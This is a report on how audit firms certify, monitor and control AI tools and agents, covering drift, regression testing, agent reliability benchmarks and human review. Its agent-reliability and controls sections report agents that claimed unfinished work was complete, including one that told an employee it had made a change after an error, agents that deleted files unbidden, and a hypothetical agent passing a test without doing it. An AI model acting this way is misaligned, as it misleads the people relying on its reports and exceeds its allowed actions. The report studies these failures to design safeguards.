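Most of the six firms in the 2025 review worked this way, but the FRC found that they generally identified changes informally. They relied on the tool's owner, who usually helps approve changes and so should know about them. Some firms' policies defined which changes require recertification. Two firms made UK owners confirm every year whether the tool had changed significantly or caused problems, and whether its central documentation was up to date. One recertified every tool at least every three years, even if nothing had changed.

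These controls are sensible for scripts. But if the supplier replaced the language model behind the contract reader, the tool's owner could still truthfully confirm that nobody at the firm had changed the tool that year.

The firms also learned little from tools in use. They counted how many teams used the more popular ones, mainly to manage licences, and one firm compared usage with targets. None formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. This finding covers every automated tool, including plain scripts, although the business magazine Raconteur reported it as a failure to monitor AI.

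Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that KPMG UK's head of audit quality replied that AI's effect on audit quality is "a subjective matter" and that the firm monitors adoption carefully. She has a point, since no single number captures the quality of an audit, but a firm can count the contracts in which a tool missed a right to return. Adoption figures would not show whether that count was rising.

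Practice has changed since the firms answered. Accountancy Age also reported that by June 2025 Deloitte was using AI to review board minutes and analyse complex contracts. The IAASB held roundtables in the second half of 2025 with more than 240 auditors, regulators and other specialists. According to the published feedback (IAASB, 2026), firms were adopting tiered certification, repeated testing, "dynamic monitoring" and procedures for escalating anomalous behaviour, though adoption varied significantly. Roundtable accounts are not a survey, so they cannot establish how common these practices are or how well they work.

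According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), some firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, although inspectors saw only limited use of it on audits in the past year. Tools that score transactions, like the journal model, are increasingly common. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI, which should be more informative than the 2024 answers.

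### Four ways a certificate goes out of date

A change log works when every relevant change passes through the firm's developers. For machine-learning tools, many do not.

| What changes | Example | Would the firm's change log show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates or withdraws the model | The contract reader gets a new language model under the same product name | Only if the firm tracks model versions and the supplier discloses the change |
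| The firm changes its own tool | Developers retrain the journal model or reword a prompt | Yes, if the log covers prompts and reference documents as well as code |
| The client's data change | A client automates postings that its staff used to make by hand | No |
| Auditors put the tool to a new purpose | A team relies on a lease-finding tool for a full summary of each contract | No |

Changes in a client's data can also undermine conventional software, as in the PCAOB's example of a control that fails once credits appear in a file. But someone reading that control's code could find the assumption that every amount is positive, while reading the journal model's parameters would not reveal such an assumption.

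Auditors can start using a tool for a new purpose without anyone deciding that they should. In its 2026 guidance, the FRC describes an AI tool that checks contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. An auditor who mistakes the output for a summary of the whole contract may not look for obligations that require a provision, which is a liability of uncertain timing or amount. The tool has not changed and may have found every lease. A firm can reduce this risk by making teams use prompts from a library, since each prompt has a stated purpose. If auditors write their own prompts, the firm will have to review a sample to find out what they are using the tool for.

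### When a supplier changes the model

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to work step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over that period.

Those models are long out of date, and the size of the fall is no guide to current ones. The explanation is still relevant because an audit firm refines its prompts on a particular version. A newer version may be better on average but respond worse to the prompts the firm has certified. The firm therefore has to compare the two versions on its own task, regardless of the benchmark scores the supplier announces.

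Many suppliers let a customer request a specific version of a model instead of the newest one. Fixing the version prevents an unannounced replacement and gives the firm time to test the next one. But the parameters are on the supplier's servers, and the supplier will eventually withdraw an old model because running it uses chips that could serve newer ones. Requests for the old version may then fail, or the service may redirect them to a newer model. The audit team would notice a failure, but a redirected request could put an untested model into an audit without their knowledge, so the firm needs to know in advance which will happen.

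A supplier may withdraw a certified version in the middle of an audit. For example, it might announce on 1 December that the version will be withdrawn on 1 March. For clients with a 31 December year end, that notice period covers most of the audit, so the firm has to test a replacement while the specialists who could establish the correct answers are busy with clients. A team may also have read some contracts with the old version in October and have to read the rest with the new one in March. If it then compares the two groups, it may mistake a difference between the models for a change in the client's terms. Rereading the October contracts with the new version would remove that problem but take extra work.

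A firm can prepare by testing each successor when it appears, certifying a second model, or keeping a manual procedure that teams still know how to perform. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, expects the firms it supervises to maintain fallback options and understand their reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA also criticised firms that had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed. Audit firms that rent the same models depend on suppliers in the same way, although the FCA's guidance is not written for audits.

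An open-weight model gives the firm more control, because nobody can withdraw a copy on the firm's own servers. The firm will still need to replace those servers, and it should treat new hardware as a change too, because switching hardware altered some of the labels in Suzuki's test.

### When the firm changes the tool

A firm knows when it changes a tool itself, but the change can affect more than the developers intended. Rewording a contract-reading tool's prompt to catch more rights to return could make the tool worse at extracting delivery dates. The FRC warns that further training a supplier's model on the firm's own examples, known as fine-tuning, can worsen performance on other tasks and undermine reliance on the supplier's testing.

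Changes to a tool's reference documents are easy to overlook. In the FRC's contract-selection example, the tool evaluates clauses using accounting guidance that the firm has curated. If someone replaces a guidance note, the tool may classify the same contract differently even though the model, code and prompt are unchanged. The firm should therefore record the contents of the document store in the log and retest the tool when they change.

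Some models are designed to be retrained for each client, like the neural network in the FRC's journal-entry example. Central specialists could hardly repeat the full certification hundreds of times a year. They can instead certify the training procedure on a range of ledgers and have each audit team run a short acceptance test, such as planting 20 improper entries in a copy of the client's ledger to see whether the newly trained model flags them. Twenty entries are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but the test should reveal a training run that has gone badly wrong.

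### Measuring drift in the journal model

With frozen parameters, the journal model can still become less reliable if the entries it receives no longer resemble those in its training or test data. This is drift, and one common measure of it is the population stability index. The firm sorts entries into categories and compares the share in each category now (observed) with the share in the earlier data (expected):

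index = Σ (observed − expected) × ln(observed ÷ expected)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum covers all the categories. Suppose the model was tested on a ledger in which software posted half of the entries and staff posted the other half. The client then automates more of its accounting.

| Who posts the entry | Expected | Observed | Contribution to index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 70% | 0.20 × ln(1.4) = 0.067 |
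| Staff | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.6) = 0.102 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.169 |

The index is about 0.17. The difference and the logarithm are both positive when a share rises and both negative when it falls, so every contribution is positive or zero, and increases in one category cannot cancel decreases in another. Under a rule of thumb from credit scoring, an index below 0.1 is a small change, 0.1 to 0.25 is moderate and anything higher is large. These limits are conventions, and no auditing standard adopts them.

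Comparing a client's current data with the data used in certification helps a team decide whether the certificate covers that client at all. A comparison with the client's previous year shows what has changed, but a client could be stable from year to year and still never have resembled the ledgers on which the firm tested the model.

Small samples produce false alarms. Even if nothing has changed and the earlier data are plentiful, chance alone gives an average index of roughly (k − 1) ÷ n, where k is the number of categories and n is the number of new entries. For ten categories and 100 entries, that is 0.09, almost enough to count as a moderate change. A small subsidiary could therefore trigger alarms regularly, while a ledger of a million entries would not.

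The index can also miss a large change in how features combine. Suppose staff used to post half of a client's entries, all by day, and software posted the other half, all at night. The client then moves its accounts team overseas and reschedules the software, so staff now post at night and software by day. Half of the entries still come from staff and half still arrive at night, so the index is zero for both features. But every entry now has a combination that was absent from the model's training data. The firm can catch this by applying the index to the model's scores as well, since the model would score many more entries as unusual.

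### Changed inputs and wrong answers

The index measures changes in the mix of entries, not the accuracy of the model. The journal model may handle the extra automated entries perfectly well despite an index of 0.17, and it may give wrong answers even when the index is near zero. If a manager hides 200 false sales in a category that normally holds 100,000 of a ledger's million entries, those sales add less than one millionth to the index.

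The meaning of an entry can also change while the data look the same. Suppose the directors will receive a bonus this year if revenue exceeds £50 million. Large round-sum sales on 31 December may be as common as last year and get the same low scores, but auditors have a new reason to examine them. An auditor who knew about the bonus would notice this change, which drift monitoring would miss.

The AUASB recommends that, after the first year of using an AI tool on an audit, auditors consider how changes in the client's business, operations, contracts and data may have affected the tool and its outputs. But according to the FRC, when firms investigated weaknesses in their audits, a common cause was risk assessment that relied too heavily on the previous year's approach. A team that reuses last year's plan may also reuse last year's conclusion about the tool.

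Measuring wrong answers directly, the obvious alternative, is harder for an auditor than for a lender. A lender eventually learns which borrowers have defaulted, but an auditor may learn of a missed fraud only when the company collapses years later, or never. Until then, the firm's records will show a journal entry that the model scored as ordinary and an audit that ended without a problem. Retraining the model on those records would teach it to treat the fraudulent entry as normal.

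Regulatory inspections are too few to show how often a tool is wrong. The FRC inspected 116 audits in 2025/26 and found that three needed significant improvements. Even if the same faulty tool had contributed to all three, nobody could estimate its error rate from them. Inspectors also assess whether auditors did their work properly rather than trying to find every error in the accounts. A firm that wants to know how often its tools are wrong therefore has to pay people to check the tools' output.

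### Regression tests

A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases with known answers after a change and compares the new results with the old. For the contract reader, the firm could reuse the 300 contracts that its specialists read for certification. Rerunning the tool would take little work because the specialists have already established the answers.

The comparison should be contract by contract. Suppose the firm tests a new version of the language model and gets these results:

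| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 283 | 7 |
| Old version wrong | 8 | 2 |

The new version reads 291 contracts correctly, up from 290, but it misreads seven that the old version read correctly. If those seven have no clear pattern, the firm may accept the update. If they are all German or all involve the same returns clause, the firm has found a weakness that the average didn't show, and can exclude such contracts or change the prompt.

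To judge whether the new version is better or worse overall, the firm needs only the contracts that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If neither version were better, each of these contracts would be equally likely to favour the old or the new, like a coin toss. A split of seven to eight is unremarkable. If ten contracts had become wrong and only two had become right, the firm should worry, because a fair coin gives at least ten heads in 12 tosses only about 2 per cent of the time. The contract reader's answers also vary between runs of the same version, so the firm should first run the old version twice on the same contracts and count the differences.

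The firm should keep some of the 300 contracts hidden from its developers, so that they cannot fit the prompts to the whole set. The set also becomes less representative as clients adopt new terms. The firm can add contracts on which the tool has failed in live use, but it should report the results on them separately, because mixing in more and more failures would make each new version look worse than the last.

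### Checking live work

The fullest check is to run the tool beside a complete conventional audit. The Irish Times' *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) reports that KPMG did this in 2026 for a FTSE 250 company, without relying on the AI's results, and that PwC has run several similar projects. Differences between the tool's results and the auditors' need a third opinion, since KPMG thought the AI had sometimes gone deeper than its own team. The AUASB suggests that auditors consider parallel work in a tool's first year on an audit, though few firms would want to pay for it every year.

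Afterwards the firm can have specialists reread a random sample of the contracts that its tool has processed across all audits. The sample must include contracts in which the tool found nothing. Suppose the tool misread 1 per cent of contracts at certification and the firm wants to detect a rise to 5 per cent. A single error in a sample of 60 is weak evidence of a rise, because such a sample would contain at least one error about 45 per cent of the time even if the rate had not changed. Requiring more errors before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but the firm then needs a larger sample to catch most real changes.

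| Contracts reread | Errors that raise the alarm | Chance of alarm if the error rate is still 1% | Chance of alarm if it has risen to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 or more | 2% | 58% |
| 300 | 8 or more | 1% | 98% |

The check also has to be quick. If most of a firm's audits finish in March and the results arrive in April, the partners will already have signed their opinions. Rereading a few contracts each week from January would give the firm some chance of halting use of the tool in time. Audit teams can help by reporting errors. In the FRC's contract-selection example, the firm trains auditors to watch for signs that the tool is sorting a client's contracts wrongly. Such reports are useful warnings, but they cannot replace the random sample.

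### Triggers and withdrawal

The FRC's 2026 guidance lists five reasons a firm may choose to recertify a tool. They cover much more than the recorded changes that triggered recertification at most firms in 2024. The table compares the five reasons with triggers that a firm could set for the contract reader and the journal model, though the guidance would cover the journal model only as part of a larger system.

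| Event | What the firm could do | Closest reason in the FRC's list |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, setting or hardware | Run the whole regression set several times | Updates that materially alter performance |
| Changed prompt or reference document | Run the whole regression set | Updates that materially alter performance |
| Retrained journal model | Plant improper entries and compare old and new flags on one ledger | Updates that materially alter performance |
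| Client's data move beyond a set limit | Have the team check a sample before it relies on the tool | Not named |
| New purpose | Certify the tool for that purpose | Materially different use case |
| Too many errors in live checks | Suspend the tool and investigate | Observed performance issues |
| New accounting or auditing rule | Revise the known answers, then retest | Revised auditing standards, regulatory guidance or internal policies |
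| Supplier announces withdrawal | Test a successor or prepare the manual procedure | Not named |
| A year without a full test | Repeat the test with fresh contracts | Passage of time |

The FRC does not present its list as complete, and "system inputs", which it mentions alongside components, could be read to include a client's data. Naming client changes would still be safer, because the central specialists who decide on recertification may not hear about them. The list also omits changes in accounting standards, which can change what the contract reader should extract.

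The wording about updates is hard to apply because a firm cannot know whether an update has materially altered performance until it has tested the tool. The firm could solve this by running a quick regression test after every update, followed by full recertification if the results move beyond a set limit. It would have to choose this limit, like its original tolerance, before it sees the results.

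Firms also need rules for taking a tool out of use. When the FRC reviewed six firms, only some had policies for retiring tools. The FRC expected few retirements, though more as firms adopt newer technology. The rules should name someone who can suspend a tool without the agreement of the team that built it, and set the error rate at which that person must act. They should also cover audits that have already used the tool. If the firm suspends the contract reader in February, it has to find every audit that used the faulty version since September. Teams that have not yet signed can reread the affected contracts by hand, provided they followed the AUASB's advice to allow time for alternative procedures in their plans. For audits already signed, the firm must work out whether the error could have hidden a material misstatement, starting with the clients for whom the affected contracts bring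 in the most revenue.

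## Agents that choose their own steps

The contract reader still extracts terms after its supplier replaces the language model, though it may do so better or worse than before. An agent can carry out a different procedure on every audit, even if no one has changed the agent.

Suppose an auditor asks an agent to test whether a manufacturer with a 31 December year end has recorded its sales in the right year. Under the manufacturer's standard contracts, customers take control of the goods on delivery, so a sale delivered in January belongs to the new year even if the invoice has a December date. The agent can search the client's ledger, contracts and delivery records. It might proceed like this:

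1. A language model, acting as the orchestrator, restates the instruction as a goal: find sales that the client recorded in the wrong year.
2. It writes a work programme: list the invoices from the two weeks on either side of the year end, fetch the delivery record for each, compare the dates and investigate any mismatch.
3. It calls a tool, which means that it writes a structured request, such as one for the delivery record of invoice 20417. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.
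4. It combines the results and follows up mismatches, for example by reading a customer's contract.
5. It compares the work with the goal, then either returns to an earlier step or stops and drafts a conclusion.

A component called a workflow engine runs this loop. According to the FRC's 2026 guidance, the engine controls which components run and in what order, which tools the model may call, and how the system recovers from errors, and the orchestrator often influences these decisions. Designers usually need to limit the number of steps, because the model may never end the run itself. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tested agents on banking, consulting and legal tasks, and ended any run after 250 steps because agents that went on longer were typically stuck in a loop.

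### Certifying a procedure that nobody has written

The manufacturer has delivery notes, but a software company may have none, so the agent would have to look for evidence of when each customer gained access to the product. The agent should change its procedure for such a client, but a certifier who has tested it only on manufacturers has never seen the new procedure. The procedure can also change between two runs on the same client. The agent might test the 40 largest invoices in one run and 40 randomly chosen ones in the next.

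The FRC says giving the orchestrator more autonomy often makes a system more flexible but may carry greater risk. It advises firms to evaluate the system's architecture. However, neither of its two worked examples involves an agent that designs its own work programme, so firms have little guidance on how much testing such an agent needs.

Benchmarks also differ in whether agents choose their own steps. Huang and colleagues gave their agents the audit plan, so their results show how well models carry out procedures that someone else chose. *Herculean* (2026) includes 67 audit cases in which the agent receives a company filing as six linked documents and has to work out which records to compare. A firm that wants an agent to plan its own work needs tests like these.

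Certifiers could plant sales with wrong dates in copies of several clients' ledgers and count how many the agent finds, whatever steps it takes. For an audit, they would also have to check the steps, because an agent that copied the client's own list of late deliveries might report every planted error without having tested anything.

### How sound parts produce a wrong conclusion

The FRC uses "combination risk" for the danger that a system fails because of how its components work together. It identifies three forms, all of which could arise in the manufacturer's test.

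Interface risk is the risk that components do not communicate as intended. Suppose the ledger lists 740 invoices for the four weeks, but the software that connects the agent to the ledger sends at most 500 at a time. The agent does not request the rest and treats the 500 as the full list. The delivery system then returns a field called "date", which holds the day the goods left the warehouse, but the agent treats it as the day they arrived. A machine that left on 30 December and arrived on 4 January now looks like a correct December sale. The connector and the delivery system both worked as designed, so each would pass a test on its own.

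The FRC suggests using a standard such as Model Context Protocol, which sets a common format for exchanges between AI systems and other software. A common format makes it less likely that information gets lost, but it cannot guarantee that the agent will interpret a term such as "date" correctly.

Amplification is the growth of a small error as later steps build on it. Suppose the agent finds 36 late deliveries and reads one customer's contract. It misreads a clause about insurance during transport and concludes that the customer takes control of the goods when they leave the warehouse. The error would hardly matter if it affected only one £3,000 sale, but the agent saves the conclusion as the client's standard terms and uses it to clear all 36 sales, worth £900,000.

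A series of components can distort information even when each one does its job. A customer writes, "We think the second pallet came after New Year, but the driver's sheet is missing." One component shortens this to "customer unsure when second pallet arrived, driver's sheet missing". The next has to fit many such notes into a table, so it enters "delivery date unconfirmed". In the draft conclusion, this becomes part of "a few dates awaiting confirmation". Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but the customer's belief that the pallet came after New Year has been lost.

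Comparing the number of invoices tested with the number in the ledger would reveal the missing 240 immediately. The misread clause is harder to catch, because someone would have to question the agent's new rule before the agent used it to clear the other 35 sales. This is why the FRC recommends placing reviews early in the workflow.

### Misreading or losing the goal

An agent can also carry out every step accurately but still perform the wrong test. In the manufacturer's case, it might interpret "sales in the wrong year" as only sales recorded in December that belong in January. It would then miss sales that the client recorded in January for goods delivered in December. Checking each step against the agent's own programme would not reveal the omission, because the programme omits those sales too.

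The agent may also start with the right goal but end up pursuing a different one. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long task, the system may repeatedly compress earlier text to make room, and the FRC warns that this can change the meaning of the original prompt. For example, "find sales recorded in the wrong year" might become "match invoices to delivery records" and then "resolve unmatched invoices". The agent may then mark an invoice as resolved once it finds a delivery record, even if the delivery date shows that the sale was recorded in the wrong year.

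The FRC suggests requiring the system to record the goal, its current state and its key intermediate outputs. Designers could go further and have the workflow engine insert the auditor's original words into every prompt. If the engine stored the agent's restatement instead, it would preserve any misreading from the first step.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose the test takes twenty steps, all of them necessary. The agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and errors on different steps are independent. The probability that all twenty are right is

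0.99²⁰ = 0.818

or about 82 per cent. Independence matters fairly little to this result. If errors never occurred in the same run, the figure would be 80 per cent, and if they always occurred together it would be 99 per cent. The number of steps matters more. A client with messy records might require forty steps, and the same agent would then get everything right only 67 per cent of the time. A firm that certified it on tidy clients would not know this.

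Checks and retries can improve the odds of a correct result. The table assumes that the agent corrects every error that a check catches, and that the check never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

| | Errors left per step | All twenty steps right |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1% | 82% |
| A check catches 80% of errors | 0.2% | 96% |
| The same check, but it is blind to half of the errors | 0.6% | 89% |

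The last row could describe a second language model that also mistakes the dispatch date for the delivery date. It would approve the error every time the system ran the check.

The FRC recommends splitting complex tasks into simpler steps, but also removing unnecessary steps because each is an opportunity for error. By the same arithmetic, splitting one step that is right 97 per cent of the time into three independent ones improves accuracy only if each of the three is right more than about 99 per cent of the time.

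### One success in eight, or eight out of eight

If an agent completes a task correctly in 90 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent, it will succeed in all of eight runs 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸) and will almost certainly succeed in at least one. A single success is useful to an auditor only if someone can tell which run was right. A firm will use the agent on many audits and normally rely on one run in each, so success in every run is closer to what it needs. The 43 per cent figure assumes that every task is equally hard, but models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

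*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of success. It gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund, updating an insurance claim or granting a bank employee access to a system. Every model attempted each task 20 times, starting from the same records. A program then checked the final state of the records, so an agent could take any valid route but failed if it made a wrong or unwanted change. The table shows results for five of the models.

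| Model | Average success per run | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Kimi K3 completed more tasks at least once than any other model, so a supplier that advertised the best of 20 attempts could rank it first. GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same average as Kimi K3 but was reliable on more than three times as many tasks. An audit firm could use Astra if it could identify the types of task on which Astra fails and exclude them. Kimi K3 fails on so many tasks that excluding them would leave few it could be used for.

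Other tests also show a large gap between the tasks agents sometimes complete and those they complete every time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that one model passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five. Vidgen and colleagues found that their best agent, based on Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in 24.0 per cent of runs. Over eight runs of each task, it succeeded at least once on 36.7 per cent of tasks and every time on 13.4 per cent. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

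Retrying helps least when an agent has to change course. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) labels multi-stage analytical tasks "go", "divert" or "stop". On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right in all three attempts at the same task, and the best agent did so on 11.1 per cent of the tasks. The failures recurred from one attempt to the next. An auditor's agent would have to make a similar change if it found that a client's delivery records were unreliable and had to look for other evidence.

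An agent's performance can also vary between cases of the same type, and might vary in the same way between clients. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten versions of each type of task in a business system. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 78.7 per cent of the time but handled all ten versions of only 40.6 per cent of task types. This share was highest for well-specified entries such as catalogue requests, and zero in every category that involved reading or calculating a displayed value, which auditors do routinely.

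These are mostly office tasks, so the percentages do not transfer to audits. The way agents fail may be more relevant. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that about 85 per cent ended with a closing message and no outstanding question, as if the work were complete. In one, an agent tried to upgrade an employee's access, received an error message, and told the employee that it had made the change. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, at least 96 per cent of failures involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. The sorting rules inflate that share because they put every run with such a failure in this category, even if it had other faults. Even so, certifiers should make the agent's tools fail during testing and check what it reports.

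*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing agents over repeated runs, with minimum acceptable results set beforehand. It also recommends reporting success, consistency, rule-breaking and recovery from errors separately. Separate reporting suits an audit firm because a good average should not offset an agent's tendency to report unfinished work as complete.

### What EY and KPMG have deployed

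Firms introduced agents while this evidence was still accumulating. In April 2025, KPMG (2025) announced agents that check expenses against supporting documents and search for unrecorded liabilities. On 7 April 2026, EY (2026) announced the global roll-out of a multi-agent system built into EY Canvas, the platform that 130,000 of its staff use on 160,000 audit engagements. EY expects the system to support all audit activities by 2028. It says the launch followed "extensive and successful testing and piloting", but it gives no test results in the announcement. It also does not say on how many of the 160,000 engagements agents have produced audit evidence.

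KPMG (2026) launched its own system, KPMG Clara intelligence, in the United States on 17 November 2026. According to the firm, more than 125 American teams and 500 teams worldwide received it during the year. KPMG aims to use the system on all its American private-company audits in 2027 and to introduce it on public-company audits in phases. The agents draft preliminary risk assessments and documentation, and automate parts of control testing and sample evaluation. KPMG says auditors review the results and remain responsible for the final judgement. It also says that analysing whole populations of transactions shortened some engagements by up to three and a half weeks, but it publishes no error rates.

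The most ambitious trial is KPMG's parallel audit of an unnamed FTSE 250 company. A team spent four months building more than 100 agents, according to a Financial Times account carried by the Irish Times. The agents gathered and analysed data, suggested next steps and drafted conclusions. Staff set the agents' objectives, supplied information from previous audits, checked the work periodically and challenged the conclusions. KPMG said the agents asked better questions than its auditors in some situations, but a person had to intervene when an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. A partner "signed off" the experimental audit, though KPMG did not rely on it.

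A parallel audit tests the whole system on a real client, which component tests cannot do. But the published account does not report how many errors the agents made or missed, how often they agreed with the conventional team, or whether a second run would have reached the same conclusions. Readers cannot calculate an error rate from the one reported intervention, because they do not know how many tasks the agents attempted or how thoroughly staff checked the work. KPMG also evaluated its own experiment. ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* notes that the firm had not answered a request for further details by publication.

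KPMG plans to extend the trial to up to 20 larger audits. Even if none of the 20 had a serious error, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 14 per cent, by the same formula as for the contract reader. The firm would learn more from the many procedures within those audits, provided it recorded the result of each.

### What familiar controls can restrict

When people fix the workflow in advance, certifiers regain much of what they lose when an agent plans its own work. In the FRC's contract-selection example, people designed the whole workflow, and the tool can do little on its own initiative beyond referring difficult judgements to an auditor. For the manufacturer's test, designers could write the five steps themselves, and a reviewer could read them and notice that they omitted January sales. The language model could still misread a contract while carrying out a step. A fixed sequence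 may also fail on an unusual client, so the FRC suggests adding branches and loops. Each addition gives certifiers another path to test.

*AUDITFLOW* (2026) describes a system for checking company filings in which agents choose what to investigate, but conventional tools retrieve the facts and do the calculations. An agent normally cannot finish until it has used certain required tools. A firm could similarly prevent its agent from finishing until a date-comparison tool had processed every invoice the agent selected. This would guarantee that the comparison took place, but not that the agent had selected the right invoices or supplied the right dates.

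Permissions limit what an agent can do to the client's systems and the audit file. Vidgen and colleagues found that agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs, although they were never told to delete anything. Read-only access would have prevented all of these deletions, whereas an instruction in the prompt would have worked only if the model followed it. A firm should also count the forbidden actions that its software blocks, since frequent attempts suggest that the agent has misunderstood its task. But read-only access doesn't prevent an agent from choosing the wrong document or drawing the wrong conclusion from the right one.

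Output rules can require every invoice to have a delivery date and a document reference, and the total to agree with the ledger. These rules would catch the 240 missing invoices but would accept the dispatch dates as delivery dates, because they are valid dates from a genuine record.

An activity log records each tool call and its result. It is better evidence of what happened than the model's stated reasoning, because ordinary software can record events as they occur. KPMG says its trial system recorded the agents' interactions with documents down to individual characters. Hyde reports in *KPMG deploys Microsoft Agent 365 and Copilot across its global workforce* that a deal with Microsoft also lets the firm use Agent 365, a product for monitoring and controlling agents centrally, in its audit platform. In Li and colleagues' access example, a log would show the error message that contradicted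 the agent's claim. Nobody could read every line that 100 agents produce, but a program could search for unresolved errors or for conclusions that cite documents the agent never opened. A log is less helpful for finding omissions. It would contain no entry for the January sales, and only someone who knew the test should include them would notice they were missing.

Approval points make the agent pause until a person authorises it to continue. The FRC says firms can place them when an intermediate output is ready, before the agent takes a particular action, or after a certain amount of time or activity. For the manufacturer's test, an auditor could approve the work programme before the agent fetches any records, when January sales would still be easy to add. A second approval could come before the agent applies a new rule to a group of mismatches. The auditor might not spot the misread clause,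 but the agent should at least have to show it alongside the number and value of the sales the rule would clear.

Designers can also let the agent decide when to ask for help, as in the FRC's contract-selection example. This saves the auditor time but depends on the agent recognising when it is unsure. In Li and colleagues' test, many failed runs ended as if the work were complete, so a firm should fix the most important approval points in advance and make the agent stop at them however confident it appears.

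## What human review can and cannot catch

Suppose the contract reader misreads 5 per cent of a client's contracts. A firm can estimate that rate through certification, but only someone working on the audit can find the misread contracts. The less the firm learns from central testing, the more it depends on that person's review. The FRC accepts this trade-off in its 2026 guidance. Less review may be enough if a tool performs consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it. The firm may need more review if auditors write their own prompts, because central tests then provide less confidence.

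### What ISA 220 requires

ISA 220 (Revised), whose UK edition is the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220* (2021), sets out the rules on reviewing audit work. Paragraph 29 makes the engagement partner responsible for direction, supervision and review. Direction means telling team members what their work is for and how to do it, supervision means following their progress and dealing with problems, and review means examining what they have done.

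The partner can assign these tasks to others, as the IAASB explains in a guide to the international version. But the partner must personally review the documentation of significant matters and judgements and determine that the amount and timing of review suit the audit. Before signing the opinion, the partner must determine that the team has enough appropriate evidence. The partner need not read the whole file, and can ordinarily depend on the firm's processes for approved technology.

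These duties concern people's work. The standard defines the engagement team as the partners, staff and other individuals who perform audit procedures, so the contract reader is not a member. Reviewers check its output as part of the work of whoever used it. A manager who reviews a junior's notes on a contract does not usually read the contract too, because the junior has read it. If the junior copied the notes from the tool, they may look the same, but nobody at the firm has read the contract.

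The standard also allows a lighter review when the same person did the same work last year and little has changed. Last year's work is a poor guide to how a tool will perform this year, since the supplier may have replaced the model.

ISA 220's application material lists overreliance on automated tools among the things that can weaken an auditor's scepticism. It describes automation bias as favouring automated output even when contradictory information casts doubt on it. It suggests responses that include warning the team, bringing in more experienced staff and reviewing certain working papers in more depth. The standard does not specify how many errors a review should catch.

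### Wrong statements and missing ones

Citations let a reviewer check what the contract reader reports, but not what it has missed. If the tool reports that a contract gives no right to return goods, it may have no clause to cite, and the reviewer has to read the rest of the contract to be sure.

Researchers similarly distinguish two effects of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises them as errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when people miss a problem that the software did not flag.

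A reviewer can look for omissions faster than by reading everything. Searching the contract for "return" and "refund" is one way, but it would miss a clause that lets the customer "send back any unit it has not resold". The reviewer can also compare the tool's output with other records. If the client gave a customer credit in January for unwanted goods, and the tool found no right to return them, the reviewer should ask why. This check works only if a customer has already used the right.

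### The board-minutes example

In the first of the FRC's two worked examples, a tool summarises a client's board minutes to help auditors assess risk. It summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes across the year, and combines the results. Its prompts instruct it to include any matter whose relevance is unclear.

The auditor must still read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate. Where the summary conflicts with what the auditor knew about the client, or affects the risk assessment, the auditor must examine the cited passages in more detail. The firm suggests in its guidance that the reviewer be someone who understands the client. The firm considered building a more complex tool that might have let auditors skip reading the minutes, but it doubted that current models could consistently produce good enough summaries.

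A tool that summarises minutes saves less time than one might expect, because the auditor still has to read the minutes carefully. Its main benefits are that it directs the auditor's attention and may flag something the auditor would have missed. Suppose an auditor working alone would notice 90 per cent of the important matters in the minutes, and the tool's summary includes 80 per cent of them, all of which the auditor notices. If the auditor reads the minutes as carefully as before and finds 90 per cent of the matters the summary omits, the auditor misses only 2 per cent of the total. But if the auditor trusts the summary, skims the minutes and finds only 40 per cent of the omitted matters, the auditor misses 12 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without the tool.

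### The contract-review example

In the second example, where a tool selects higher-risk contracts for testing, the firm relies much less on the reviewer. Before using the tool, the team has to confirm that the client, its revenue and its contracts meet the firm's criteria. After that, the auditor has three main checks to make:

- whether the overall output is consistent with the auditor's understanding of the client;
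- how to extract or evaluate a passage when the tool is unsure and asks for help;
- whether anything found while testing the selected contracts suggests that the tool has sorted contracts wrongly, or that the others are riskier than expected.

Nobody has to check each classification, but the FRC warns that auditors may wrongly believe they have no responsibility for the contracts the tool did not select.

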